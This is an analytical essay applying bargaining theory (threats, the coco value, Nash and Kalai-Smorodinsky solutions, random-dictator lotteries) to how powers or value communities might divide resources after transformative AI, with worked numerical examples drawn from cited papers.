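Each party does better by making the threat, whatever the other does. When both make it, they still divide the resources equally, as they would have done without threats, but failing to agree would now leave them a combined 120 units worse off than the agreement, instead of 60.

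All this assumes that the parties can commit to carrying out their threats. Once talks have failed, A would rather keep its 20 units than spend 10 of them on harming B, so B would not believe a threat that A could drop. *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game* (Houba and Bolt, 1997) analyses a version without commitment and gets different results from the standard model. The problem may be smaller when parties deal with each other repeatedly, because others may not believe a party that has backed down before. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) argues that enforcing threats is much less problematic in repeated games with contracts than in Nash's one-off game.

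### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, developed Nash's idea into a formula for two parties who can pay each other. They call the result the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. It separates any game into a part where the players have the same interests and a part where one player's gain is the other's loss. If an outcome pays the players *a* and *b*, then

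(a, b) = ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) + ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2).

The coco value gives each player half of the largest total payoff the two can reach together, plus that player's result from a contest in which each tries to get as far ahead of the other as possible.

Kalai and Kalai illustrate this with two hot-dog sellers, who each choose between an airport with 40 customers a day and a beach with 100. The first seller makes $1 per hot dog and the second makes $2. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally.

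| First seller's place | Second seller's place | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Airport | $20 | $40 |
| Airport | Beach | $40 | $200 |
| Beach | Airport | $100 | $80 |
| Beach | Beach | $50 | $100 |

The sellers earn the most together, $240, when the first is at the airport and the second is at the beach, so equal shares would be $120 each. In the contest, both sellers do best by going to the beach, where the second earns $50 more than the first. The coco value takes half of this difference, $25, from the first seller's equal share and adds it to the second's, which gives the first $95 and the second $145. To reach these amounts, the first seller goes to the airport, the second goes to the beach, and the second pays the first $55.

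The coco value conflicts with the outside-option principle. In another example from Kalai and Kalai, a manufacturer and a distributor can profit from selling an item together, but the manufacturer could also sell it to someone else. Once the outside price exceeds the cost of production, each further dollar adds 50 cents to the manufacturer's payoff and takes 50 cents from the distributor's. With a joint profit of 100 and an outside profit of 30, the manufacturer would get 65, compared with 50 in the alternating-offers game. The coco value, like Nash's threat game, allows binding commitments, so the manufacturer can commit in advance to an outside sale that it would otherwise have no reason to make.

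Defining a party's fallback as the most it can guarantee itself without the other's cooperation can give threats even more influence, though the definition might appeal to someone who dislikes threats. Kalai and Kalai imagine a game in which the first player chooses between an outcome where both players get 2 and one where the second player gets 0. The second player can guarantee itself only 0, because the first could choose the harmful outcome. A rule based on these guarantees gives the first player 3 and the second 1, even if causing the harm would ruin the first player. The coco value gives them 2 each in that case, and 3 and 1 only if the first player would still get 2 after causing the harm.

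Kalai and Kalai's formula does not extend directly to three or more players, because the contest has a well-defined value only for two. In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman propose a value for any number of players that also reflects their ability to threaten one another. With two players, it equals the coco value.

### Whether threats should affect the division

Kalai and Kalai present the coco value mainly as advice for an arbitrator and describe it as fair. But in the 100-unit example, an arbitrator who followed it would give A 5 extra units because A could waste 10 units to destroy 20 of B's. The threat adds nothing to what the parties can share. Counting it also encourages them to prepare for conflict, since A would gain by acquiring the weapon before the talks if doing so took less than 5 units.

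Kalai and Kalai defend counting threats by pointing out that a rule which ignores what parties can do may also create bad incentives. Suppose two neighbours share a lawn and either can water it. The one who waters it gets a benefit of 1 and the other gets 5, so a payment of 2 to the one who waters leaves each with 3. Then one neighbour's sprinkler breaks. If the other had to water the lawn and accept 1, the neighbour with the broken sprinkler would get 5, so both would have had a reason to break their own sprinkler first. The coco value avoids this because a player never gains by losing an option. It might be better, though, if parties could gain by giving up weapons, and under the coco value A would lose 5 units by disarming.

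It is also hard to separate extortion from ordinary trade, because in both cases one party asks for something and says what it will do if the other refuses. Forethought suggests they differ in whether the other party would wish the first had never been involved. Suppose Alice does not care about animals and will mistreat many of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her resources. Whether or not he does, Bob would probably think the world would have been better without her involvement. Someone who buys a coin from a collector would not think this about the collector.

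One way to exclude extortion is to define the disagreement point as what each party would have if the other left it alone. In the example of the 100 units, each party then has a fallback of 20, and the division is equal. The philosopher David Gauthier's limit on the starting position is a proposal of this kind.

Leaving someone alone has no clear meaning until we know who is entitled to what. Kalai and Kalai accept that if one neighbour owns the lawn and the other only enjoys looking at it, it may seem unfair for the owner to demand payment for watering it, even though the actions and benefits are the same as when the lawn is shared. Similarly, most people would not call it interference when the second hot-dog seller joins the first at the beach, even though the first seller's profit falls from $100 to $50. If nobody owns a galaxy, it is unclear whether a party that settles it first has harmed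 those who wanted it or only used an opportunity that was open to all.

Even if the parties agree on a non-interference baseline, A may still be able to harm B after the talks fail. B would then get nothing if it refused 45 units, even if an arbitrator had ruled that it was entitled to 20. As with a stolen fallback, A may have no selfish reason to accept the fair division.

B could instead commit never to reward extortion. If A knows that B will reject any division that gives it less than 50 units, A gains nothing by threatening and might lose 40 units by carrying out the threat. But this works only if A learns of B's commitment before binding itself to the threat. If A has already bound itself, B must choose between 45 units and nothing. Both parties therefore have a reason to commit early, and if each does so without knowing that the other has, A ends up with 10 units and B with nothing.

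B might also refuse because it thinks A is bluffing. Suppose B gets 45 units if it gives in, 50 if it refuses and A backs down, and nothing if it refuses and A carries out the threat. A risk-neutral B should then refuse only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that A is bluffing. An overconfident B could overestimate that chance and refuse when it should give in. In Nash's theory, the parties never carry out threats because they are rational and fully informed, but real negotiators are often not fully rational or fully informed.

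### Threats in a future shaped by trade

Forethought argues that the possibility of threats greatly weakens the case for optimism about dividing the future through trade. A group that knows enough about what others want to trade with them may also know what they most want to avoid. Will MacAskill notes in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that some groups might be able to modify themselves or make binding commitments to produce things others consider bad. The technology that makes contracts reliable could therefore do the same for threats.

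Carrying out even a few threats could do great damage if bad outcomes count for more than good ones, or take far fewer resources to produce. Suppose a unit of resources spent on something terrible outweighs 100 units spent well. If parties used 1 per cent of all resources to carry out threats, the harm would outweigh the good done with the other 99 per cent. Forethought adds that people with the best values could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat, because they may be less willing to make threats.

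This argument shows that the loss could be very large, but not how likely it is. Forethought gives no probability that groups would carry out such threats, and says it has not studied the subject in depth. It also explains that there is little public writing on threats because learning about them can make them more likely, which makes researchers reluctant to spread their work.

Forethought doubts that every party would agree to an effective law against extortion, or that such a law would last. In the example of the 100 units, a ban would reduce A's share from 55 to 50. A could refuse to support the ban unless the others gave it 5 units, the amount it would have gained from the threat.

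## Power at the AI transition as the disagreement point

If the United States and China could not agree on how to share the resources of the future, each might try to take all of them. Each side's fallback would then be a gamble on gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) models a deal between two powers in this position, made before either knows which would win.

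### A race for 10,000 units

The US and China each start with 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. The US wins with probability *p* and China with probability 1 − *p*, and they agree on *p*. A deal would divide the 10,000 units for certain.

Forethought assumes that both powers care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The utility of *r* units is log10(r). Winning has a utility of 4 and losing 0, so the expected utility of racing is 4p for the US and 4(1 − p) for China.

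We can use these utilities to calculate each power's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount it values as much as the race. For the US, solving log10(r) = 4p gives 10^(4p) units, and China's certainty equivalent is 10^(4(1 − p)) units. At even odds, both are 100 units. Each power would receive about 5,000 units from the race on average, so each would give up 98 per cent of that average to avoid the risk.

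Subtracting both certainty equivalents from the 10,000 units gives the surplus:

10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)).

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.80 | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The US prefers an even split to the race as long as 4*p* is less than log10(5,000), or about 3.7. This holds up to a *p* of about 0.92. By the same reasoning, China accepts an even split when *p* is above about 0.08. Either power would therefore accept half even if it had a 90% chance of winning everything.

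These results depend heavily on how much the loser keeps. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, the certainty equivalents at even odds would rise from 100 units to 1,000, and both sides would accept an even split only if their chances of winning were between about 15 and 85 per cent, a narrower range than before.

### From the odds to the shares

Forethought leaves open which of the acceptable deals the powers would choose, but we can apply the standard bargaining solutions to its model. If the US gets *x* units, Nash's solution maximises

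(log10(x) − 4p) × (log10(10,000 − x) − 4(1 − p)).

The table compares the US shares under this solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with those under a simpler rule, which gives each power its certainty equivalent plus half of the remaining units.

| Chance that the US wins | Half of the remaining units | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 57.9% | 74.0% | 78.5% |
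| 0.95 | 81.5% | 91.6% | 93.8% |
| 0.99 | 95.6% | 98.0% | 98.5% |

The Nash shares stay close to the odds. With log utility, Nash's rule makes the ratio of China's share to the US share equal to the ratio of the US gain in utility to China's. The US could gain at most about 4(1 − p) and China at most about 4p, so the ratio of China's share to the US share is close to (1 − p) to p. When both powers are equally cautious, their caution creates a large surplus but hardly changes how Nash's rule divides the resources.

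If both powers have linear values, so that each additional unit of resources is worth as much as the last, their shares in a deal exactly equal their odds of winning the race. An 80 per cent chance of getting everything is worth 80 per cent of the resources to one power, and the other power's 20 per cent chance is worth 20 per cent. These fallbacks add up to all the resources, so a deal creates no surplus and neither side has a reason to prefer it to the race.

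Such parties gain from a deal only if conflict would destroy something. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives the example of two people who can agree on a division of $100 or each pay $20 to fight over it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) uses a similar model in which war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize. A risk-neutral state with probability *p* of winning then has a fallback of p(1 − d).

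Suppose a race between two powers has a 10 per cent chance of leaving nothing for either, and the stronger side otherwise wins with a probability of 0.8. Out of 100 units, the fallbacks are 72 and 18. The surplus is 10 units, and Nash's solution divides the resources 77 to 23. The weaker side gets 3 units more than its odds alone would give it, because the risk of destruction reduces its rival's fallback by 8 units and its own by only 2.

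A race could destroy the prize for both sides in more than one way. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that nuclear powers could go to war and that humans could lose control to the AI systems, in which case neither country would win.

### Who gains from waiting

Forethought argues that the powers should make a deal as early as possible, because the expected surplus shrinks over time. If rational parties expected their estimate of *p* to rise, they would already have raised it, so today's estimate must equal the average of tomorrow's possible estimates. The surplus is also a concave function of *p*, so it falls more when *p* moves away from even odds than it rises when *p* moves the same distance towards them.

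For example, suppose *p* is 0.8 now and news next year will change it to 0.7 or 0.9, with equal probability. The surplus is now 8,409 units. It will become 9,353 or 6,016, which averages 7,685, so the expected surplus falls by 724 units.

If the powers always split the surplus equally in units, the stronger side benefits from this delay. The US would get 5,789 units today. After waiting, it would get either 5,308 or 6,989, an average of 6,148. China would get 4,211 today but an average of only 3,852 after waiting. Forethought also concludes that the stronger side has a reason to hold out, but adds that the weaker side can prevent the delay by offering better terms now, using the surplus that the delay would have destroyed.

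The conclusion is right for these numbers, but the surplus is a misleading measure of what the powers save. A deal next year would still divide all 10,000 units, so China loses whatever the US gains on average by waiting. Waiting also does not improve the race itself. The average of the US certainty equivalents rises from 1,585 to 2,306 units, but the expected utility of racing stays at 3.2.

An early deal helps because waiting turns each side's share into a gamble. With log utility, the US values an even chance of 5,308 or 6,989 units the same as a guaranteed 6,091, and China values its prospects at 3,759. These add up to 9,849, about 151 units less than the total available, so a deal now could leave both better off. The greater danger of delay is that one side wins before they have agreed on anything.

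The incentive to hold out also depends on the bargaining rule. Under Nash's solution, the US would get 78.5 per cent if it settled now, and either 68.8 or 88.5 per cent if it waited until next year. It would value that gamble the same as a guaranteed 78.0 per cent, so it would rather settle now. China would have an even stronger reason to settle now, since waiting would turn its 21.5 per cent into a gamble worth 19.0 per cent.

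### Shared odds and enforceable terms

These calculations assume that both sides know the odds and know that the other side agrees. Fearon shows how disagreement about the odds can leave no deal that both sides would accept. If both people in the $100 example are certain of winning, each values the fight at $80 and neither will settle for less. With linear values, a much smaller disagreement is enough to rule out a deal. Two powers that each put their chance of winning at 60 per cent, and accept that there is a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, would each demand at least 54 of the 100 units. In Forethought's model, two equally optimistic powers could still make a deal unless each put its own chances above about 92 per cent.

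Talking might not resolve the disagreement, because each side gains from exaggerating its strength. According to Rendall and colleagues, AI capabilities are also harder to count than planes or missiles, and assessments of them are often wrong. A state might have secretly broken into its rival's systems, but revealing this to get better terms could destroy the advantage. It might also be unaware that its own systems have been compromised.

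Disagreement about values may instead create gains. In a reply to finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a reader called OscarD suggests that the US and China build one superintelligence together and let it reflect on moral questions, using texts from both traditions. Both countries might be willing to sign because each might expect its own view to prevail, though at most one could be right. The proposal would also remove the danger of two armed camps expanding into space.

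Even powers that agree on the odds may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Suppose they accept Nash's division at *p* = 0.8, which promises China 21.5 per cent, and a breakthrough then raises *p* to 0.99. The US could now get almost everything by breaking its promise. If China expects this, it may prefer to fight while it still has a one-in-five chance. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts of power can cause war this way even when states have complete information, because the side gaining power cannot commit to the agreed terms.

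Forethought proposes several remedies. The powers could grow in proportion, watch each other closely and retaliate against small violations, which works only if no single violation can be decisive. They could give AI systems the authority to enforce the terms against the country that built them, but each side would have to verify what the other's system really does, which may be difficult. They could also jointly create an impartial military force. Forethought is unsure whether any of these arrangements would work, but is more hopeful than not.

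*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the US could credibly promise not to abuse a decisive strategic advantage over its adversaries if it gained one. It concludes that this would be hard if adversaries were very confident that the US would both gain the advantage and abuse it. Reassurance is more promising while they remain uncertain, since it only has to keep their fear below the level at which they would attack. This is a separate reason to negotiate early that doesn't depend on the size of the surplus.

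### What power consists of

The number *p* summarises several kinds of power. A country needs capable AI systems, the computing power to train and run them, a supply of advanced chips, and enough military strength to protect all of this and turn a technical lead into control. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

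A country that is behind may be able to sabotage the leader, for instance through cyberattacks or strikes on data centres, which can improve its fallback even if it has little chance of winning. Suppose the leader wins with probability 0.4, the laggard wins with probability 0.1, and with the remaining probability of 0.5 they block each other and get half each. With linear values and 100 units to divide, the leader's fallback is 40 + 25 = 65 and the laggard's is 10 + 25 = 35, which gives the laggard much more bargaining power than its 0.1 chance of winning would suggest.

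It is uncertain how much sabotage could achieve. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to eliminate a rival's programme, and they find it hard to imagine the US or China attacking a nuclear-armed state over activity that looks harmless. But they think either country might risk nuclear war to stop its rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if an explosion in AI capabilities were clearly under way. Espionage could also erase a lead without an attack.

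Nuclear weapons may matter most for how much the loser keeps. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers or build an impenetrable missile defence. They also report Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such efforts. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) likewise includes opposing views on whether such AI would change the nuclear balance. If deterrence survives, even a country far behind might keep much more than 1 unit out of 10,000, and the surplus from a deal would be smaller than Forethought calculates.

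President Trump said in September 2026 that the US is "leading China, and all others". Rendall and colleagues, writing that October, say that there is no guarantee the US would win a race, and that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. Neither claim implies a value for *p*, because whether a country that leads in AI today could take control later also depends on chip supply, sabotage and nuclear deterrence. Analysts who accept the same facts could reasonably put *p* at 0.6 or 0.9. In Forethought's model, the US's Nash share would be 59 per cent if *p* is 0.6 and 88 per cent if *p* is 0.9.

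### Racing for a better fallback

If a country's share depends on its odds, it can get a larger share by improving those odds before the talks. With linear values, each percentage point is worth one per cent of all the resources. Both sides have this incentive, so they may spend a great deal without changing their relative position.

A simple contest shows how large the waste can be. Two risk-neutral parties spend *a* and *b* units competing for a prize worth 100 units, and each party's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. The first party's expected payoff is 100a/(a + b) − a. It should keep spending until another unit raises its expected winnings by only one unit, which happens when 100b/(a + b)² = 1. The same condition holds for the second party, so both spend 25 units. They then divide the prize equally, as they could have done without spending anything, but together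 they have used up 50 units, half the prize's value.

The bargaining rule affects how heavily the parties arm. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models two parties who can use their labour to produce either goods or weapons. Weapons improve a party's chance of winning contested land in a fight. After arming, the parties divide the land peacefully by a rule they know in advance. The paper compares three such rules, which are the egalitarian solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and the equal sacrifice solution, in which each party gives up the same amount of utility relative to its best possible agreement.

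When the parties start with the same resources, each gets half the land under every rule. But they arm most under the egalitarian solution and least under equal sacrifice, so equal sacrifice leaves both better off. Under the egalitarian solution, a party that arms reduces the surplus for everyone but keeps the benefit of its better fallback. Under equal sacrifice, weapons have only an indirect effect, through the best agreement each side could get. When the parties are very different, Anbarci and colleagues find there may be no rule that both prefer.

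The same pattern appears in Forethought's model. Starting from even odds, we can calculate how much a power's share grows when its chance of winning rises by one percentage point:

| Rule | Increase in share, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 4.6 |
| Nash | 0.9 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.7 |
| Equal sacrifice | 0.05 |

The egalitarian rule gives both powers equal gains in utility, here treating their log utilities as comparable. Its name is misleading, because it gives 99.6 per cent of the resources to a power with an 80 per cent chance of winning. That power can gain very little utility from a deal, so the rule limits its rival to an equally small gain.

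Anbarci and colleagues conclude that norms against making threats can save resources, even if the parties continue to arm. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* extends their model to parties who can also trade. If the gains from trade are large enough, the egalitarian rule or equal sacrifice can support a peace in which nobody arms, whereas Nash's rule always leads to some arming. But a country that expects its rival to bargain hard over relative strength cannot rely on such a rule, and would take a risk by disarming alone.

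Fear of losing can keep a race going even when both sides expect it to harm them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which deploying advanced AI first has a negative expected value, but letting the rival deploy first is even worse. If going first is worth −5 and going second −20, each country prefers to go first, although both would be better off if neither did. The paper argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to help because they don't change these payoffs.

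*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose between racing and pausing, and accounts for the size of the gap between them. The leading state may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the trailing state may be tempted to cut corners on safety to catch up. A narrow lead could be dangerous for both, because each can plausibly change the result by moving faster.

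A deal that fixed the shares in advance would, if it held, remove the reward for improving one's odds. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) makes a similar case for AI systems that two nations can own jointly. If the nations cannot agree on what a shared system should do, each may prefer to build its own, with less time to make it safe. Temporary deals are a weaker remedy. Forethought notes that if both powers know an agreement will soon expire, they may start racing for a stronger position in the next round of talks, and the agreement could collapse early.

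## A lottery over who decides as the disagreement point

The *random-dictator lottery* is a hypothetical fallback in which a draw picks one party to decide everything. Someone chooses the weights that set each party's chance of being picked, whereas in a race for control, each party's chance of winning depends on its computer chips, weapons and capacity for sabotage.

Suppose there are *n* parties with weights w1, w2 and so on, which add up to 1. Let x1 be the first party's favourite outcome, x2 the second party's, and so on. The fallback of party *j* is then

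dj = w1 × uj(x1) + w2 × uj(x2) + … + wn × uj(xn).

If the disagreement point is a lottery over who decides, a party's fallback is its average utility across all the parties' favourite outcomes, weighted by each party's chance of being chosen. The fallback therefore depends on what the other parties want as well as on the party's own chance of being chosen.

The weights might reflect how many people belong to each community or, if the parties are moral theories, how likely each theory is to be true. A community with no army can have a weight of 0.2, and a country does not gain weight by building a better AI system. Nobody has to hold the lottery, because its purpose is to fix the point from which the parties measure their gains.

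The lottery can be wasteful when it is actually used to make decisions. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (2017) measures an outcome by its total distance from everyone's favourites and compares this with the lowest possible total. Following a randomly chosen person can double that total on average, and can nearly double it even when almost everyone agrees. Suppose 99 people want the same policy and one person wants a policy one step away. The majority's policy has a total distance of 1. The lottery has a 99 per cent chance of a total of 1 and a 1 per cent chance of a total of 99, which averages 1.98. This waste matters less when the lottery is only a fallback, because it gives the parties a reason to agree on something better.

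### Three communities and 100 units

Suppose three value communities with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are dividing 100 units. If they fail to agree, a lottery with those weights as probabilities gives one community all the units. Each community wants all the units for itself, and its utility is the square root of the units it gets. Winning gives a utility of 10, so the fallbacks are expected utilities of 5, 3 and 2. Squaring these gives certainty equivalents of 25, 9 and 4 units, which leaves a surplus of 62 units.

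If the communities receive *a*, *b* and *c* units, Nash's solution maximises

(√a − 5) × (√b − 3) × (√c − 2).

At the maximum, moving a tiny amount from one community to another leaves the product unchanged. This requires √a(√a − 5), √b(√b − 3) and √c(√c − 2) to be equal, and they are all about 13.2 when the shares are as follows:

| Community | Weight | Certainty equivalent | Nash share |
|---|---|---|---|
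| First | 0.5 | 25 | 47.8 |
| Second | 0.3 | 9 | 29.5 |
| Third | 0.2 | 4 | 22.7 |

The smallest community gets more than its weight because an extra unit adds a lot to the utility of a community that has few. At a division of 50, 30 and 20, another unit would increase the third community's gain over its fallback by about 4.5 per cent, while losing a unit would reduce the first community's gain by only 3.4 per cent. Moving a unit from the first to the third therefore raises the product of the communities' gains.

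With linear values, the shares equal the weights and a deal creates no surplus, just as in a race between parties with linear values.

### Moral theories as parties

The idea of using this lottery in a bargain comes partly from work on how one person should act when unsure which moral theory is true. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories as parties and weight each by the person's credence, or degree of belief, in it. No fact determines what would happen if the theories failed to agree, so they look for a disagreement point that leads to sensible advice.

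The random-dictator lottery is one candidate for the disagreement point. Another is the *anti-utopia point*, which gives every theory its worst available result, even if no single option is the worst for all of them. A third is whatever would result from doing nothing, or from choosing on non-moral grounds.

One of their examples shows why the choice matters. Abdullah has to choose between grant proposals and is torn between two forms of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. They rate the proposals like this:

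| Proposal | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine experiments on rats | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah finds the two theories equally plausible. Without the rat experiments, the anti-utopia point is 10 and 0, and Nash's solution is to fund the disease programme. Adding the experiments, which neither theory supports, lowers the point to −50 and 0 and changes the solution to the cash transfers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest avoiding this by calculating the anti-utopia point from efficient options only. The random-dictator point is 15 and 5 with or without the experiments, because it depends only on the option each theory ranks highest.

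Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also use credences as the exponents in a weighted Nash solution. The weights can therefore affect the fallbacks, the exponents or both. In the example of the three communities, the results are:

| Where the weights enter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery fallbacks only | 47.8 | 29.5 | 22.7 |
| Exponents only, with fallbacks of zero | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Both | 57.1 | 27.3 | 15.6 |

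Using the weights both in the lottery and as exponents favours the largest community, because its weight counts twice. But using them as exponents prevents a community from gaining by splitting into several parties. Suppose the first community enters the talks as two parties with the same goal and a weight of 0.25 each. The unweighted rule counts its gain twice and raises its total share from 47.8 to 57.2 units, while the weighted rule leaves its share unchanged.

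The lottery can also result from a bargain that starts from a different fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that if two theories disagree about two options and the fallback is the anti-utopia point, their weighted Nash solution is the random-dictator lottery. With credences of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, the first theory's option gets the probability *λ* that maximises λ^0.7 × (1 − λ)^0.3, which is *λ* = 0.7.

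They see a drawback in this tolerance for gambling. If two theories have linear values, their rule ranks splitting a charity budget in proportion to the credences equally with tossing a weighted coin for the whole budget. They doubt that people who like to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin. The objection seems even more serious for the long-term future, since the rule would rank a 50/30/20 division equally with a draw that gave one community everything.

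### Deciding one question at a time or all together

The results also depend on which decisions the parties negotiate together. In another example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She is equally torn between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The table shows how good each combination is, with utilitarianism first:

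| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund work on extinction risk | 10 and −10 | 9 and 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9 and −9 | −10 and 10 |

If she treats the two choices separately, the theories rank the options in opposite orders each time, so there is nothing to trade. The Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each choice, which gives an average value of 0 under both theories. There is a one in four chance that she would end up killing one person and funding help for the homeless, a combination worth −9 under both theories.

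If she considers both choices together, she can settle each one by the theory to which it matters more. She lets two people die and funds work on extinction risk, so each theory gets 9. The random-dictator lottery would give each theory 0, as the separate coin tosses do.

Two communities dividing space could face the same problem if one cares mostly about the Milky Way and the other mostly about distant galaxies. They might split both regions if they negotiated over each one separately, whereas joint talks would let each community take the region it values most.

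Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this dependence as a weakness, because nobody can plan every decision in a lifetime at once and any smaller grouping looks arbitrary. The main rival approach, maximising expected choiceworthiness, scores the options on a common scale and chooses the one with the highest average, weighted by credence. It avoids the problem if the theories agree that the issues are separable. Partly for this reason, they tentatively favour a version of it in their 2019 draft.

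### A share of resources instead of a chance to decide

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) describes the later published version of the draft as more evenly balanced. The paper defends bargaining but uses a different fallback for anything divisible. Each theory has an imaginary representative who owns a share of a person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in that theory. If the representatives don't reach a deal, each spends its share as it likes.

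In one of their cases, Jane is unsure whether to give her fortune to a deworming programme or to local soup kitchens. The representatives have nothing to trade, so she divides her donation in proportion to her credences. A proportional split as the fallback would give the three communities 50, 30 and 20 units for certain, and they could not improve on it because each wants only its own units. The third community's fallback would rise from a gamble worth 4 units under the lottery to 20 guaranteed units, but its final share would fall from 22.7 to 20 because the other two communities' fallbacks would also improve.

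Trade becomes possible when the representatives would otherwise work against each other. Suppose Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours paying for fertility treatment so that more happy people exist, and anti-natalism, which favours contraception because it holds that creating people wrongs them. If each representative spends half the money, their efforts cancel out. Both see some value in malaria nets, so they agree to spend everything on those. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' figures, this raises each theory's score from 0 to 3.

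For choices between indivisible options, they again use a lottery as the disagreement point. In an example about rescuing animals from flooding mineshafts, blocking the first shaft scores 10 on both of two theories. Blocking the second scores 20 on the first theory and 5 on the second, and leaving both open scores 16 and 8 respectively. A draw at equal odds between the theories' favourites has an expected score of 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second, so both theories' representatives prefer to leave the shafts open.

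The lottery is harder to accept when no compromise is available. Suppose someone has 10 per cent credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and 90 per cent in a theory that forbids it. The lottery gives a 10 per cent chance of pushing him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They also offer a version that always takes the option most likely to win the draw. If two communities used this version to allocate an indivisible prize and could not make a deal, a community with 51 per cent of the weight would always get it.

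Kaczmarek and colleagues answer the objection about separate and joint decisions by saying that the options should be the plans a person can decide on now. Jenny can easily consider the four combinations of her two choices, so she should treat them as one decision. This gives a definite answer for a person, but negotiators might be able to combine or separate many issues, and whoever sets the agenda could then influence the shares.

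### When a party's favourite outcome is terrible for others

The random-dictator lottery has a serious problem if one party wants something that others find terrible. In the trolley and fertility examples, the theories conflict over what is right. A community with a much weaker preference for such an outcome could also lower its rivals' fallbacks.

Suppose A and B have equal weights and linear values, and there are 100 units to divide. Each unit in A's hands is worth 1 to A and nothing to B. B can use each of its units harmlessly, which is worth 0.9 to B, or in a way that A abhors, which is worth 1 to B and −1 to A. If the harmful use were impossible, each would get half the units.

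With the harmful use included, B's favourite outcome gives A −100. A's fallback falls from 50 to 0, because it is an average of 100 and −100, while B's rises slightly from 45 to 50. If A receives *x* units and B uses the rest harmlessly, Nash's solution maximises

x × (90 − 0.9x − 50),

which gives A about 22 units and B about 78. B gives up the harmful use, as it would under an ordinary deal, but gains 28 units. If that use were twice as bad for A, A would get nothing at all.

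B has made no threat here and may be too weak to carry one out. It benefits only because it slightly prefers the harmful use. This gives B a reason to exaggerate that preference, or even to cultivate it. Giving each party half the resources as its fallback doesn't help, because B could spend its 50 units harmfully and cancel the value of A's 50, which would make the fallbacks 0 and 50 again.

*Worst Case in Voting and Bargaining* (Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin, 2021) studies this weakness by asking what each party can secure if all the others act against it. With three parties and six possible outcomes, a random dictator gives each party a one-in-three chance of its best outcome but may leave it with its worst otherwise. If each party can instead veto one outcome before a fair draw among the rest, each can rule out its worst. Even if the other two parties veto its best two outcomes, it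 has an equal chance of getting its second-, third- or fourth-worst.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues think a random dictator suits decisions such as dividing time between activities, while vetoes suit choices such as appointing someone for life. A permanent settlement of the future seems closer to the lifelong appointment. But if B could put two versions of the harmful future on the list, A could not block both with a single veto. Giving everyone a veto also requires more outcomes than parties. Otherwise, the best guarantee they can all have is an equal chance of every outcome.

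Another solution is to bar the winner of the hypothetical draw from using resources to harm others. This would restore the equal division in the example, but the parties would first have to agree on what counts as harm. Anti-natalists and total utilitarians, for instance, would each say that the other's favourite policy does harm.

The lottery can also be undefined when a party is indifferent between outcomes, a case that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set aside. Suppose the third community needs only 10 units and does not care what happens to the other 90. The first community's certainty equivalent is still 25 units if the third would waste the leftovers after winning the draw, but about 48 if the third would give them to the first. The rule for leftovers could therefore greatly affect the shares.

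### Whether the parties should accept the lottery

The main argument for the lottery is that it prevents power from determining the shares. A community with 20 per cent of the weight has the same fallback whether it owns a thousand data centres or none, so it has no reason to arm before the talks. Minorities also do better than they would if the fallback were a majority vote. With linear values and two communities of 51 and 49 per cent, majority rule gives the smaller one nothing, while the lottery gives it 49 of the 100 units.

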